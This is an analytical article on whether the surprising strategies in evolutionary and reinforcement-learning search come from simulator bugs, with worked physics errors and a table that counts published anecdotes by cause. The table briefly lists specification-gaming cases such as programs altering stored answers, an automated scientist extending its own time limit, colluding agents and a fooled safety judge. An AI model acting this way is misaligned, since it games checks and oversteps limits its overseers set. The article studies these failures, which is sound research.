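# Simulator bugs and surprising strategies in open-ended search

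## What the simulator-bug explanation claims

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are computer methods that find solutions by trial and error, and both have long produced solutions that their users did not expect. In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players evolve a squad of simulated robots and put up walls so that the robots will learn to steer around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, trace the wiggle to a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

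The weak form of the simulator-bug explanation is that most of the well-known surprises come from faults in the simulator that the search exploited. The strong form adds a prediction that the surprises would vanish if the simulator were accurate. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. Suppose that nine in ten of the known surprises are bugs, but that a search with no bugs to exploit produces surprises of some other kind. A count of anecdotes would then support the weak form, but better simulators still wouldn't make the search predictable.

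### How the searches work

Evolutionary search starts from a population of candidate solutions, each stored as a string of numbers or instructions (its genome). A program runs every candidate and scores it with a fitness function, which doesn't specify how to get a high score. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. The program then copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards the low scorers, and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of generations.

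In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes) to collect more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that might gain reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and lose some for breaking it.

In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also evolving, so every improvement on one side changes what works for the other. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, describes an example in Tierra, a block of computer memory full of self-copying programs. Short parasites appeared that could reproduce only with the help of longer host programs, followed by resistance to the parasites, and then by programs that exploited the parasites to reproduce themselves. The counterpart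 in reinforcement learning is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program needed more than a million games of self-play before its moves rivalled those of the best human players, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The agents of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), famous for "box surfing" in simulated hide-and-seek, also learned by self-play.

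Novelty search drops the target and keeps the candidates that behave most differently from the rest. Kenneth Stanley conceived it after breeding pictures on the website Picbreeder, where an alien face turned within a few steps into a car that he had not been looking for. Quality-diversity search restores a score but looks for many good solutions of different kinds. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell. In one project with a six-legged robot, each axis of the grid was the share of time that one foot spent on the ground. The algorithm therefore had to look for the fastest gait under every combination, including those that no engineer would have thought to request.

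Processes like these are called open-ended search when they keep producing new behaviours without a fixed end point. This was mostly still a goal for the evolving virtual worlds that Taylor surveyed, which tended to settle down after an initial burst of activity.

Many of these searches run inside a physics simulator, because simulated physics is usually much faster than the real thing. The simulator advances the world in small steps of length Δt. At each step it takes the forces that the agent has chosen, adds gravity, friction and the like, and works out the acceleration a of every body. It then updates each body's velocity v and position x. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, is

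v(new) = v + a·Δt
x(new) = x + v·Δt

Next, the simulator checks whether any bodies overlap and, if so, applies a force to push them apart. Finally, it sends the agent new sensor readings and updates the score. All of this is approximate. The motion update treats acceleration as constant during each step, which it rarely is, and the collision check can detect an overlap only after it has happened.

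### What counts as a surprise

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Surprise in this sense depends on the experimenter, so the same run may surprise a newcomer but not a veteran.

Lehman and colleagues argue that an algorithm can surprise its own author, even though it is a list of unambiguous instructions. They cite a standard result of theoretical computer science that, for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. If so, a surprising result doesn't have to come from a fault. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and ask readers to grant the original experimenters some leeway. That is fair, but it means the evidence rests on people's memories of what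 they had expected.

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) offers an older, different test for when researchers may call a behaviour "emergent". It has three conditions. The first, "design", is that someone has built the system by describing local interactions in one language, L1. The second, "observation", is that an observer who fully knows that design describes the running system in another language, L2. The third, "surprise", is that the causal link from L1 to L2 is not obvious to that observer. Whether the behaviour counts as emergent depends on how quickly the surprise fades as the observer works out the link.

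Among their examples, an artificial ant on a grid passes the test. It paints each white cell black and turns right, and paints each black cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. A wall-following robot fails because its designer gave it one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knows the two routines can deduce that it will follow walls. Simulated flocking passed when Craig Reynolds published it in 1987 but arguably no longer does, because the technique is now common in computer graphics.

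The two definitions of surprise differ on strategies that exploit simulator bugs. For Lehman and colleagues, a surprise is a failed expectation and remains one after someone has explained it, whereas for Ronald and colleagues it has to survive explanation. A wall-climbing wiggle is a surprise by the 2018 definition, but by the 1999 test it probably stops being one once a programmer finds the bug. It may not qualify even before then, because an observer who does not know about a bug is not fully aware of the design.

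The strong form of the explanation also fares differently under each sense of surprise. If surprise means lasting bafflement, the strong form is false almost from the start, because the ant's world has no physics to get wrong and still surprises people. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an evolved robot that clears 72% of the rubbish from an office floor and still amazes its designer, who cannot explain how in terms of sensors and motors. They call this "unsurprising surprise" because the designer expected to be baffled, within bounds. The strong form is an open, empirical claim only if surprise means an outcome that contradicts a prior expectation, so it needs that sense. Ronald and colleagues also suggest a simple remedy for hindsight bias, which is to write the expectations down before the run.

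### Five causes and two tests

"The simulator was wrong" can refer to several causes. The five below each have an invented example about a robot that has to carry a cup across a room.

| Cause | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engine error | The simulator departs from the physics or rules it is meant to compute | The robot's foot sinks into the floor between two time steps, and the collision code flings robot and cup across the room |
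| Interface flaw | The engine computes correctly, but the actions, sensors or edges of the world give the agent a power nobody intended | The "grip" command has no maximum range, so the robot fetches the cup from the far wall |
| Misspecified objective | The agent can maximise its score without doing what the designer wanted | The score counts the metres the cup travels, so the robot drives in circles |
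| Unmodelled resource | The search puts to use a real feature of the surroundings that the designer had not thought of | The laboratory floor has a slight slope, and the robot coasts down it |
| Valid solution | An unexpected strategy does the intended task by permitted means | The robot drives backwards, which turns out to spill less |

Strictly speaking, only an engine error is a simulator bug. A defender of the explanation could reasonably include interface flaws, because giving a gripper unlimited reach is also a failure to model the world. But the term would then cover two different kinds of problem. An engine error is a mistake in implementing a specification, while an interface flaw can be part of a specification that the programmers implemented perfectly, and a more accurate physics engine would not remove it.

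Two tests help to tell the causes apart. The repair test is to fix the suspected fault, run the search again and see whether surprises persist. If the particular strategy disappears, the repair probably removed its cause. The strong form depends on a separate question, whether other surprises then take its place. In NERO, the repair ended the wall-walking and the robots did what everyone had originally expected. That is what the strong form predicts, but this was only one loophole in one game.

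The transfer test is to try a strategy found in simulation on the real system. A strategy that exploits an engine error should fail there, and so should the long-range grip. But the robot that drives in circles will also do so on a real floor, because its bad scoring rule doesn't depend on the simulation. A strategy that transfers may therefore be a valid solution or the result of a misspecified objective, and a person still has to check whether the cup arrived. Failure is ambiguous too, since sensible strategies often perform worse on real hardware (the reality gap). For strategies that rely on unmodelled resources, the useful test is to move from one real setting to another, such as a room with a level floor.

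Transfer tests take a lot of resources, and they take more when many agents interact or when the obstacle courses themselves evolve. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) suggest instead training in a crude simulator and treating a more accurate one as if it were reality. One could rebuild an obstacle course in a more realistic physics engine or change some of its physical constants. They concede that this does not fully represent a move to the real world. The two simulators might also share a fault, so a strategy that exploits it would pass the test.

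### Who has argued what

Hardly anyone seems to defend the strong form in print, and its clearest statement comes from opponents. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) grant that exploits of simulator bugs may seem irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs, but they reject that conclusion. They see the underlying problem as a failure of abstraction that an agent can exploit, and the bug as one instance of it. Lehman and colleagues report that they often hear the dismissal "it is only a simulation" in conversation and from reviewers, but it concerns whether digital evolution can teach biologists anything.

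Practitioners' remarks establish a more modest claim, that search finds simulator faults where they exist. Karl Sims, who evolved block-built creatures that swam and walked in simulated physics, warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably discover and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even round-off errors. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he points visitors to a reel of outtakes showing the creatures' unexpected ways of cheating. OpenAI's hide-and-seek team wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine, and in its announcement, which The Sociable quoted, the company advertised agents using tools "to break our simulated physics". These remarks don't establish that most surprises come from simulator faults. Lehman and colleagues instead think the most likely source of surprise in digital evolution is a gap between what experimenters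 meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

The named sceptics of the hide-and-seek publicity raised objections unrelated to bugs. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, asked in Quanta Magazine whether the result should surprise anyone after earlier successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. His objection resembles the flocking problem, in which a result becomes less surprising as it becomes familiar. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work trains agents for one niche or for solving problems they have never encountered.

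On the other side, Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems, and Dharna and colleagues extend this to learning systems in general. Ecoffet and colleagues give the fullest argument, based on incentives, that open-ended search is hard to predict. In ordinary "directed" search, the score reflects the goal fairly directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions and hopes they will lead to something valuable, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and this produced human intelligence. If the search produces agents that themselves learn, those agents acquire their own aims, which can drift from what the search rewarded. Humans, for example, evolved sexual desire because it led to reproduction,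 yet they use birth control. Coevolution and path dependence make prediction harder still, because they can turn a small change at the start into a large one later.

No step of that argument depends on a faulty simulator, and its main example, life on Earth, involves no simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the collected anecdotes only in passing, partly to show that people can write fitness functions with undesirable optima. If every anecdote turned out to be a bug, they would lose an illustration, but the argument would be unaffected. Surprises that didn't involve bugs would add little support, however, because many of the anecdotes come from searches with a fixed fitness function. Ecoffet and colleagues class these as directed searches, so they provide little evidence about the long-run course of an open-ended search.

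They are also less certain than a summary of their case suggests. They write that open-ended search may contain higher-level regularities that people can predict and use, and that the biological record is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads introduced to Australia did great ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve.

Later papers extend this worry to deployment. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) discusses the same tension between creativity and control, and adds that guidance suited to an early stage of an open-ended system may stop working later. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) notes that the leading open-ended systems of the time ran in narrow simulations, and says that understanding the dangers becomes critical when such systems move to broader simulations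 and the real world. The strong form of the simulator-bug explanation instead implies that moving to the real world should end the surprises.

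## How physics simulators go wrong and why search finds the errors

A simulator can be accurate enough for ordinary use and still contain errors that a search will exploit. Karl Sims's first simulator for swimming creatures used Euler's method. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when bodies moved faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

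### Energy from the time step

Take a body part that swings about a joint like a weight on a spring. Its acceleration points back towards the middle and grows with its distance x from there, so a = −ω²x, where ω (in radians per second) measures how fast the part swings. At ω = 2 a full swing takes about three seconds, and at ω = 20 about a third of a second. Apart from a constant factor, the energy of the part is

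E = v² + ω²x²

Here v² is the energy of motion and ω²x² the energy stored in the spring. Without friction, the total for a real part would never change. Euler's method, with a time step of length h, computes

v(new) = v − ω²x·h
x(new) = x + v·h

Putting these into the formula for the energy gives

E(new) = (v − ω²xh)² + ω²(x + vh)²

Multiplying out produces −2ω²xvh from the velocity and +2ω²xvh from the position. These cancel, and the remaining terms collect into

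E(new) = (v² + ω²x²)·(1 + ω²h²) = E·(1 + (ωh)²)

So every step adds energy, wherever the part is in its swing. With h = 0.01 s, the simulator takes 100 steps per second. A part that swings at 2 rad/s gains 0.04% per step, or about 4% in a second, which hardly anyone would notice. At 20 rad/s it gains 4% per step, which multiplies its energy by about 50 in a second. A lighter part on the same joint gains energy faster because it swings faster: ω = √(k/m) for a spring of stiffness k and a mass m.

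The oscillator is a simplified model of a creature with driven joints and water resistance, so the fifty-fold gain doesn't carry over to Sims's swimmers. But the oscillator does explain the direction in which they evolved. It also shows that rounding didn't cause the fault, since the energy would grow in the same way with exact arithmetic.

Shortening the step slows the energy gain, but at h = 0.001 s the fast part's energy still grows by about half in one second. Computing the new velocity first and then using it to update the position works better. The quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv then stays exactly constant, and the energy fluctuates but stays bounded as long as ωh is below 2. By 1994, Sims had instead replaced Euler's method with one that estimates its own error at each step and adjusts the step length accordingly.

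Using a commercial physics engine didn't eliminate the problem. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on one called MathEngine, with time steps of 0.05 s. They limited the forces on the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve. Numerical errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions.

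They counted the engine's warnings for each creature, aborted any creature that triggered too many, and checked throughout for impossibly high speeds. Filters like these remove the explosions, but they would miss an error that gives a creature a small push without triggering a warning.

### Energy from the floor

Collisions are harder to simulate than swinging because the force changes abruptly. Suppose there is no gravity and one cell of a soft robot is moving down at 2 m/s when it touches the floor, exactly at the start of a 0.01 s time step. The simulator detects no overlap, so it applies no force and moves the cell 2 cm into the floor.

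At the next step, the simulator detects the overlap and pushes the cell out with a spring of stiffness 10,000 N/m. The force is 10,000 N/m × 0.02 m = 200 N, which accelerates the cell at 2,000 m/s² and changes its velocity by 20 m/s over the step. The cell leaves the floor at 18 m/s, with 81 times the kinetic energy it arrived with.

In reality, the cell's 0.2 J of energy could compress such a spring by only about 6 mm, whereas compressing it by 2 cm takes 2 J. The simulator therefore created energy when it moved the cell so deep into the floor. It created more by applying the full 200 N for the whole step, even though the cell was already clear of the floor for most of it. With a step of 0.001 s, the simulated cell sinks about 6 mm and leaves at about 2 m/s, as it should.

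These figures assume that the simulator updates velocity before position. In the original Euler order, the cell would sink another 2 cm before turning round and would leave at 58 m/s, so updating velocity first reduces the contact error but does not eliminate it.

The result also depends on when in a step the cell touches the floor. If it touches late, so that the simulator first detects an overlap of just 3 mm, it leaves at 1 m/s and has lost energy. A robot that moves at random will gain energy on some contacts and lose it on others, while a search for speed will keep the gaits that happen to hit the floor at moments that add energy.

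*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes evolving soft robots made of small cubes, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle. Each run kept a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations, and the basic score was how far a robot's centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. The robots in this project seem to have exploited a flaw in the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, which it classed as less stable. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated swiftly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated.

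The published description of the simulator, VoxCad, doesn't quite fit this story. In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2012) require the time step to be shorter than 1/(2πω), where ω is the highest natural frequency of any bond between neighbouring cells. This limit depends on the stiffness and mass of the cells, not on how many there are. The floor is as stiff as whichever cell is touching it, which they concede allows "significant floor penetration in some cases".

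For the cell in the worked example, the same formula would limit the step to about 0.0005 s, a twentieth of the step that caused the trouble. Perhaps Cheney's team used a version with a different rule, or the anecdote simplifies the rule. Under the published rule, a robot could have lengthened its step by losing its stiffest cells. The general mechanism is still plausible, because in either version the robot's design affects the accuracy of the physics used to evaluate it.

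A small body or a bouncing gait doesn't prove that a robot exploited a flaw in the simulated floor. In some of their runs, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for every cell they had, which favoured small bodies. Their list of common gaits also includes a "Jitter", in which the robot bounces its back section up and down to push itself forward. Someone would have to rerun such a robot with a shorter simulation time step to find out where its speed came from.

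Sims also met a contact fault when he bred creatures for jumping. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them impossibly high into the air. After Sims patched this fault and the swimming one, the creatures eventually evolved many other interesting ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. In terms of the repair test, the particular exploits disappeared and new behaviour replaced them, though Lehman and colleagues call that behaviour "interesting", which is a weaker claim than "surprising".

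### A force too large to store

Robert Feldt's case from 1997 involves a fault in how a computer stores numbers. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes the task. An aircraft lands on a runway and hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program brakes the drums, setting a new pressure for every 10 m of cable. (In the retelling by Lehman and colleagues the runway has become an aircraft carrier.)

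The aircraft have masses of 4,000 to 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 m/s. The program has to stop them within 335 m, with no more than 360 kN of force on the cable and 2.8 g on the pilot, and without overloading the hook. Each kind of failure adds a penalty, so a program that meets every limit scores zero.

Feldt expected this to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking with so much force that the calculated value was too large for the memory set aside for it.

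A number stored in a fixed number of binary digits wraps around like a car's mileage counter. With 16 digits, it can range from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0. Feldt's simulator sometimes got a force of zero this way, so it calculated no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. Stopping the most energetic aircraft within 335 m actually takes an average force of about 263 kN.

The anecdote's title is puzzling because it attributes the error to floating-point numbers, which under the usual standard overflow to infinity. Whole numbers wrap round to zero, so the simulator may have converted the force to a whole number at some point.

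The fault was probably gone by the time of the runs Feldt published in 1998. Each run bred 1,000 programs for 200 generations, yet the best of the 80 final programs failed 392 of its 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed 13% of them. Feldt warned that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure" for every program developed in it.

Feldt (1999) also used the search results to question the task itself. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* reports that none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the limit on the cable, and suggests that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. This finding is useful only if the simulator computes the force on the cable correctly.

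### What newer engines fix

Current engines address these faults. MuJoCo, the engine behind OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, updates velocity before position by default. For stiff or heavily damped bodies, it also offers implicit methods, which account for how the forces will change during the step. It calculates all the contact forces together by solving an optimisation problem, so it doesn't need a separate stiff spring at every point of contact. It stores quantities as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which can reach about 10³⁰⁸, and resets the simulation if a position or velocity becomes invalid or extremely large. Newer versions that run on graphics processors usually use 32-bit numbers, which are faster but round more coarsely.

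Some inaccuracy remains by design. MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, so bodies can overlap a little. Its users also have to choose a time step short enough for whatever the agent may end up doing, before they know what that will be. The hide-and-seek agents exploited faults in MuJoCo's contacts.

Standard accuracy tests can also miss the conditions that a search will favor. Hiller and Lipson checked VoxCad against textbook results for a thin beam fixed at one end. Under a small steady load, the simulated beam bent by 0.822 mm and the theoretical one by 0.823 mm. When they struck the simulated beam and let it vibrate, its slowest vibration was about 4% too fast (404 Hz against 389 Hz), and the error rose to about 10% for the sixth-slowest. The simulator is therefore excellent for calculating how far a beam sags, but a search that rewards speed will spend much of its time on fast motions,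 where the simulator is less accurate.

A shorter time step or a better numerical method can only bring a simulator closer to its own equations, and can't correct for what those equations omit. Feldt's simulator ignored the inertia of the hydraulic system and the stretching of the tape. Taylor and Massey's simulated sea applied drag to each body part but didn't model water swirling or flowing from one part to another. Hiller and Lipson write that their collision code isn't meant to support scientific conclusions about how two soft bodies interact. These omissions were deliberate, so they aren't strictly engine errors, but they can mislead a search just as badly.

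### Why selection favours errors

The faults described so far occur in a tiny fraction of all possible motions. A simple statistical model helps to explain why searches run into them so reliably. Write the score of each candidate as

score = true value + error

where the true value is the score the candidate would get in a perfect simulator. Suppose that the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Among 100 candidates, the largest error will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Among a million it will be about 4.9. Testing more candidates therefore turns up larger errors even though the simulator is no worse than before.

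A search picks the highest score, however, and the highest score needn't have the largest error. If true values and errors are independent and both normal, with standard deviations σv and σe, then error makes up on average the following share of the winner's lead over the average candidate:

σe² / (σv² + σe²)

Suppose the true distances walked by a set of robots have a standard deviation of 1 m, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Error then accounts for an average of 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the winner's apparent lead. The best of 100 robots will appear to beat the average by about 2.8 m, of which about 0.6 m is error. For the best of a million, the lead grows to about 5.4 m and the error to about 1.1 m. In both cases the winner would fall short of its score on a perfect simulator, a predictable disappointment that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The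 effect is fairly mild here because the wider search also finds a robot that really is better.

This changes if large errors are more common than the bell curve allows. Suppose the chance of an error greater than x metres falls off as 1/x³. The largest error will then typically be around 5 m among 100 robots and around 100 m among a million, while the best true value rises only from about 2.5 m to 4.9 m. As the search widens, almost all of the winner's lead comes from error, unless the true values have an equally long tail. Writers on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it, call the mild version of this effect "regressional" and the severe one "extremal".

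Faults in simulators look much more like the severe version. In the contact example, most steps involve no collision and produce no error, and then a single step multiplies the energy by 81. Feldt's overflow gave perfect scores to some of the worst possible landings. A rare fault of fixed size has a similar effect. If one robot in 100,000 triggers a fault that adds 20 m to its score, a search through 100 robots will almost certainly miss it, while a search through a million will find about ten such robots, and the winner will be one of them.

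Learned simulators are neural networks trained to predict how an environment responds. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that 99% average accuracy is little help if an agent can keep returning to the one transition the simulator gets wrong.

The model treats candidates as independent draws, but in evolution each generation starts from the winners of the last one, so a small error that helps a little can grow. The integration fault is ideal for this because it grows with speed. With a step of 0.01 s, a part that swings at 2 rad/s multiplies its energy by 1.04 in a second. At 5 rad/s the factor is 1.3, at 10 rad/s it is 2.7, and at 20 rad/s it is 50. Each mutation that speeds up the twitch raises the score slightly, so the search can climb from an invisible error to an absurd one.

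An overflow has no such slope. A force just below the limit earns a terrible score and one just above it earns a perfect score, so the search has to find the first example by chance. In Feldt's case this evidently didn't take long, perhaps because random programs often demand huge pressures. Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Robert Feldt* reproduces the abstract of Feldt's thesis, which compares this kind of search to living things that exploit a niche in their environment.

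### When the search rewards novelty

Simulator errors affect novelty search through the measurement of behaviour, since it has no performance score to inflate. If a contact fault throws a robot across the room, the robot lands where none has landed before, so the search keeps it. Once several robots have landed there, the place stops counting as new. Novelty search should therefore collect a fault and move on, whereas a search for distance stays with whichever fault it has found that carries the robot farthest. Novelty search should also collect errors that make a robot slower or clumsier, because these are as unusual as errors that make it faster.

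How much a fault matters depends on how the experimenter chooses to describe behaviour. If the search compares robots by where they end up, a fault that creates energy lets them keep reaching new places, and the search may never stop exploiting it. The same fault may add only a few odd gaits if the search compares robots by how long each foot stays on the ground.

MAP-Elites combines the two kinds of selection. If a million candidates are spread evenly over 10,000 cells of its grid, each cell's winner is the best of 100. The largest error in a typical cell is then about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 4.9 among all million. But a researcher who looks through all 10,000 winners for the most striking one is again selecting from a million candidates.

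### What better simulators should change

If a simulator's errors are normally distributed, making it more accurate should help a great deal. In the example of the walking robots, halving the standard deviation of the errors from 0.5 m to 0.25 m cuts their share of the winner's lead from 20% to about 6%. Gains against rare, large faults are less likely to last. If engineers make a fault ten times rarer, a search with ten times as many candidates should find it as often as before, and faster computers keep making larger searches possible. The lasting fixes are to remove the fault altogether or to limit how much a candidate can gain from it, as an engine does when it resets a simulation that has gone out of bounds.

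An accurate engine also leaves errors in the score itself. Taylor and Massey found a fitness function for moving forwards "surprisingly difficult to get right". When they measured how far a creature's centre of mass had moved, some swimmers gave one push at the start and then drifted to a halt. Others started out folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any swimming. Nothing in these tricks depended on bad physics. The model can include them by dividing the error in two:

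score = intended value + engine error + scoring error

Suppose again that the intended value varies with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that engine errors and scoring errors each vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Each kind of error then accounts for a sixth of the winner's lead. If the engine becomes perfect, the scoring error's share rises to a fifth. With a million candidates, its size also rises from about 1.0 m to 1.1 m, because engine errors no longer influence which candidate wins. So the theory predicts fewer exploits of bad physics and, if anything, slightly more exploitation of badly chosen scores. That counts against the strong form of the simulator-bug explanation, but only for experiments in which the score is imperfect.

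This theory can't establish the weak form, that most of the well-known surprises come from simulator faults. Estimating the proportion would require knowing how widely true values, engine errors and scoring errors varied in each system, how long their tails were, and how many really different candidates each search tried. The anecdotes don't include these figures.

Even with them, the model would give the share of a winning score that comes from error, which differs from the share of surprises that come from error. A large error may surprise nobody. Taylor and Massey, for example, thought it almost inevitable that evolution would run into an engine's weak spots, and they screened for the results. A candidate with no error may also astonish its designer by being so good. To find out how many of the surprises came from faulty simulators, somebody has to go through the individual cases and count.

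## What the collected anecdotes show when counted by cause

Two papers and a public spreadsheet contain enough cases to count by cause. In the papers, engine errors caused about one in eight cases, too few to support the weak form of the simulator-bug explanation. But that figure depends on some debatable classifications and on which cases people chose to report.

### Where the cases come from

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and picked 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and the people behind each chosen submission became co-authors. The paper first appeared in 2018 and came out in a journal in 2020. Some anecdotes share a heading, so it has 27 headings in four groups:

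- misspecified fitness functions (5)
- "unintended debugging", in which the search exposes faults in software or hardware (6)
- results that exceeded expectations (8)
- convergence with biology (8)

The August 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues covers machine learning in general, including board games, robots and language models. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented and 10 come from public sources such as interviews, papers and blog posts. Six are grouped under "Exploiting Environmental Weaknesses", the category closest to "unintended debugging".

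Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, in 2018 with 30 examples, and anyone can submit more. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally stated without achieving the intended outcome. An undated copy of the list, with its newest example from 2021, has 62 entries, 14 of which credit Lehman and colleagues. The copy has columns for descriptions and sources but none for causes.

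Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organise the first collection and wrote the second with Krakovna and others. Clune also co-authored the research behind at least five of the first collection's 27 headings. Agreement between the collections is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected people had compiled them.

### The count

The table below sorts the cases by cause, such as engine errors or interface flaws, which neither paper does itself. Each heading counts once, except for five that mix causes and count once under each of their two main ones. The 27 headings in the 2018 collection therefore become 29 entries, as do the 26 in the 2026 collection. The last row holds cases with no strategy to classify, such as a discovery about how genomes grow.

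| Cause | 2018 collection | 2026 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Engine error | **5:** carbon atoms on one point; virtual creatures that gained free energy; Feldt's aircraft; NERO; Q*bert | **2:** hide-and-seek ramps pushed through walls; monsters that never fire in a learned simulator |
| Interface flaw | **2:** a program that deleted the answer files; a tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents | **4:** endless running and box surfing in hide-and-seek; StarCraft units that left the field; programs that altered the stored answer; an automated scientist that extended its own time limit |
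| Misspecified objective | **5:** falling towers; a sorting program that returned an empty list; networks that learned the order of their food; organisms that played dead; a 20-metre lens and absurd rock layouts | **12:** a boat circling for points; StarCraft shields; a hand that only seemed to grasp; colluding agents; maps with hidden signals; a Pokémon player watching flowers; phantom items in Minecraft; a hallucinated goal in NetHack; mislabelled puzzles; a fooled safety judge; stories that all end in weddings; strained coils in a fusion reactor |
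| Unmodelled resource | **1:** a rule set and a circuit that relied on hidden features of the systems running them | **1:** the evolved radio |
| Valid solution | **8:** disabled robot arms; organisms that counted steps; the elbow-walking robot; signalling robots; spinning light-seekers; tables and dance tracks; museum pictures; gaits with muscles and bones | **9:** Go; poker; Diplomacy; repeated games; a humanoid on its hips; GPT-4 and a CAPTCHA; new mathematical sets; a research idea that a person later published; quantum optics |
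| None of these | **8:** the Picbreeder car; parasites in Tierra; shrunken fins; doubled genomes; harmful mutations on the way to a complex function; a link between genome size and mutation rate; bloated programs; genes hidden behind other genes | **1:** a language model that noticed a test |
| Total | **29** | **29** |

Engine errors make up 7 of the 58 entries (12%), or 13 (22%) if interface flaws are included. Misspecified objectives and valid solutions make up 17 each.

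A defender of the weak form could object that valid solutions, such as a brilliant move in Go, were never the kind of surprise in dispute. Without them and the last row of the table, 32 entries remain in which a search exploited something. Engine errors make up 22% of these, and engine errors and interface flaws together make up 41%. The proportions look similar in the spreadsheet, which is meant to exclude valid solutions. About ten of its 62 entries describe faulty simulated physics, and roughly another ten describe bugs in games, sensors or learned simulators.

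Another fair objection is that many of the cases didn't involve a physics simulator. A simulated robot, creature or vehicle moves through simulated physics in 14 of the 58 entries. Engine errors explain four of those and an interface flaw explains one. Five are valid solutions, three come from misspecified objectives, and the last is the case of the shrunken fins. Simulator bugs therefore explain a larger share of these 14 entries than of the full collection, but still only about a third.

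The papers' own groups do not reliably sort the anecdotes by cause. Four of the six headings under "unintended debugging" are engine errors. Another covers a student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, where a program made its first move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed and forfeited. The remaining one concerns two disabled robot arms. Only two of the six cases under "Exploiting Environmental Weaknesses" involve an engine error: the hide-and-seek ramps and a learned simulator of the video game Doom.

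Lehman and colleagues thought misspecified objectives were the most likely source of surprise. These do outnumber engine errors across the two collections, but in the 2018 collection each cause accounts for five anecdotes. They presumably based their judgement on wider experience, including the submissions they left out.

Engine errors fall from five in the first collection to two in the second, while misspecified objectives rise from five to twelve. We would expect this if engines had improved and scoring had not. But the counts are weak evidence of this because the second collection covers different methods, and many of its cases involve language models or learned judges that hardly existed at the time of the first.

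### Cases that are hard to place

Karl Sims's falling towers resulted from a fault in the scoring, though they look like a physics fault. Sims scored simulated land creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping to see legs or a snake-like crawl. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, some with a somersault that carried them further. When a uniform tower of height L topples about its base, its centre of mass moves L/2 sideways, so a 20-metre tower averages 1 m/s over the ten seconds without any muscles. A real tower would do the same. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

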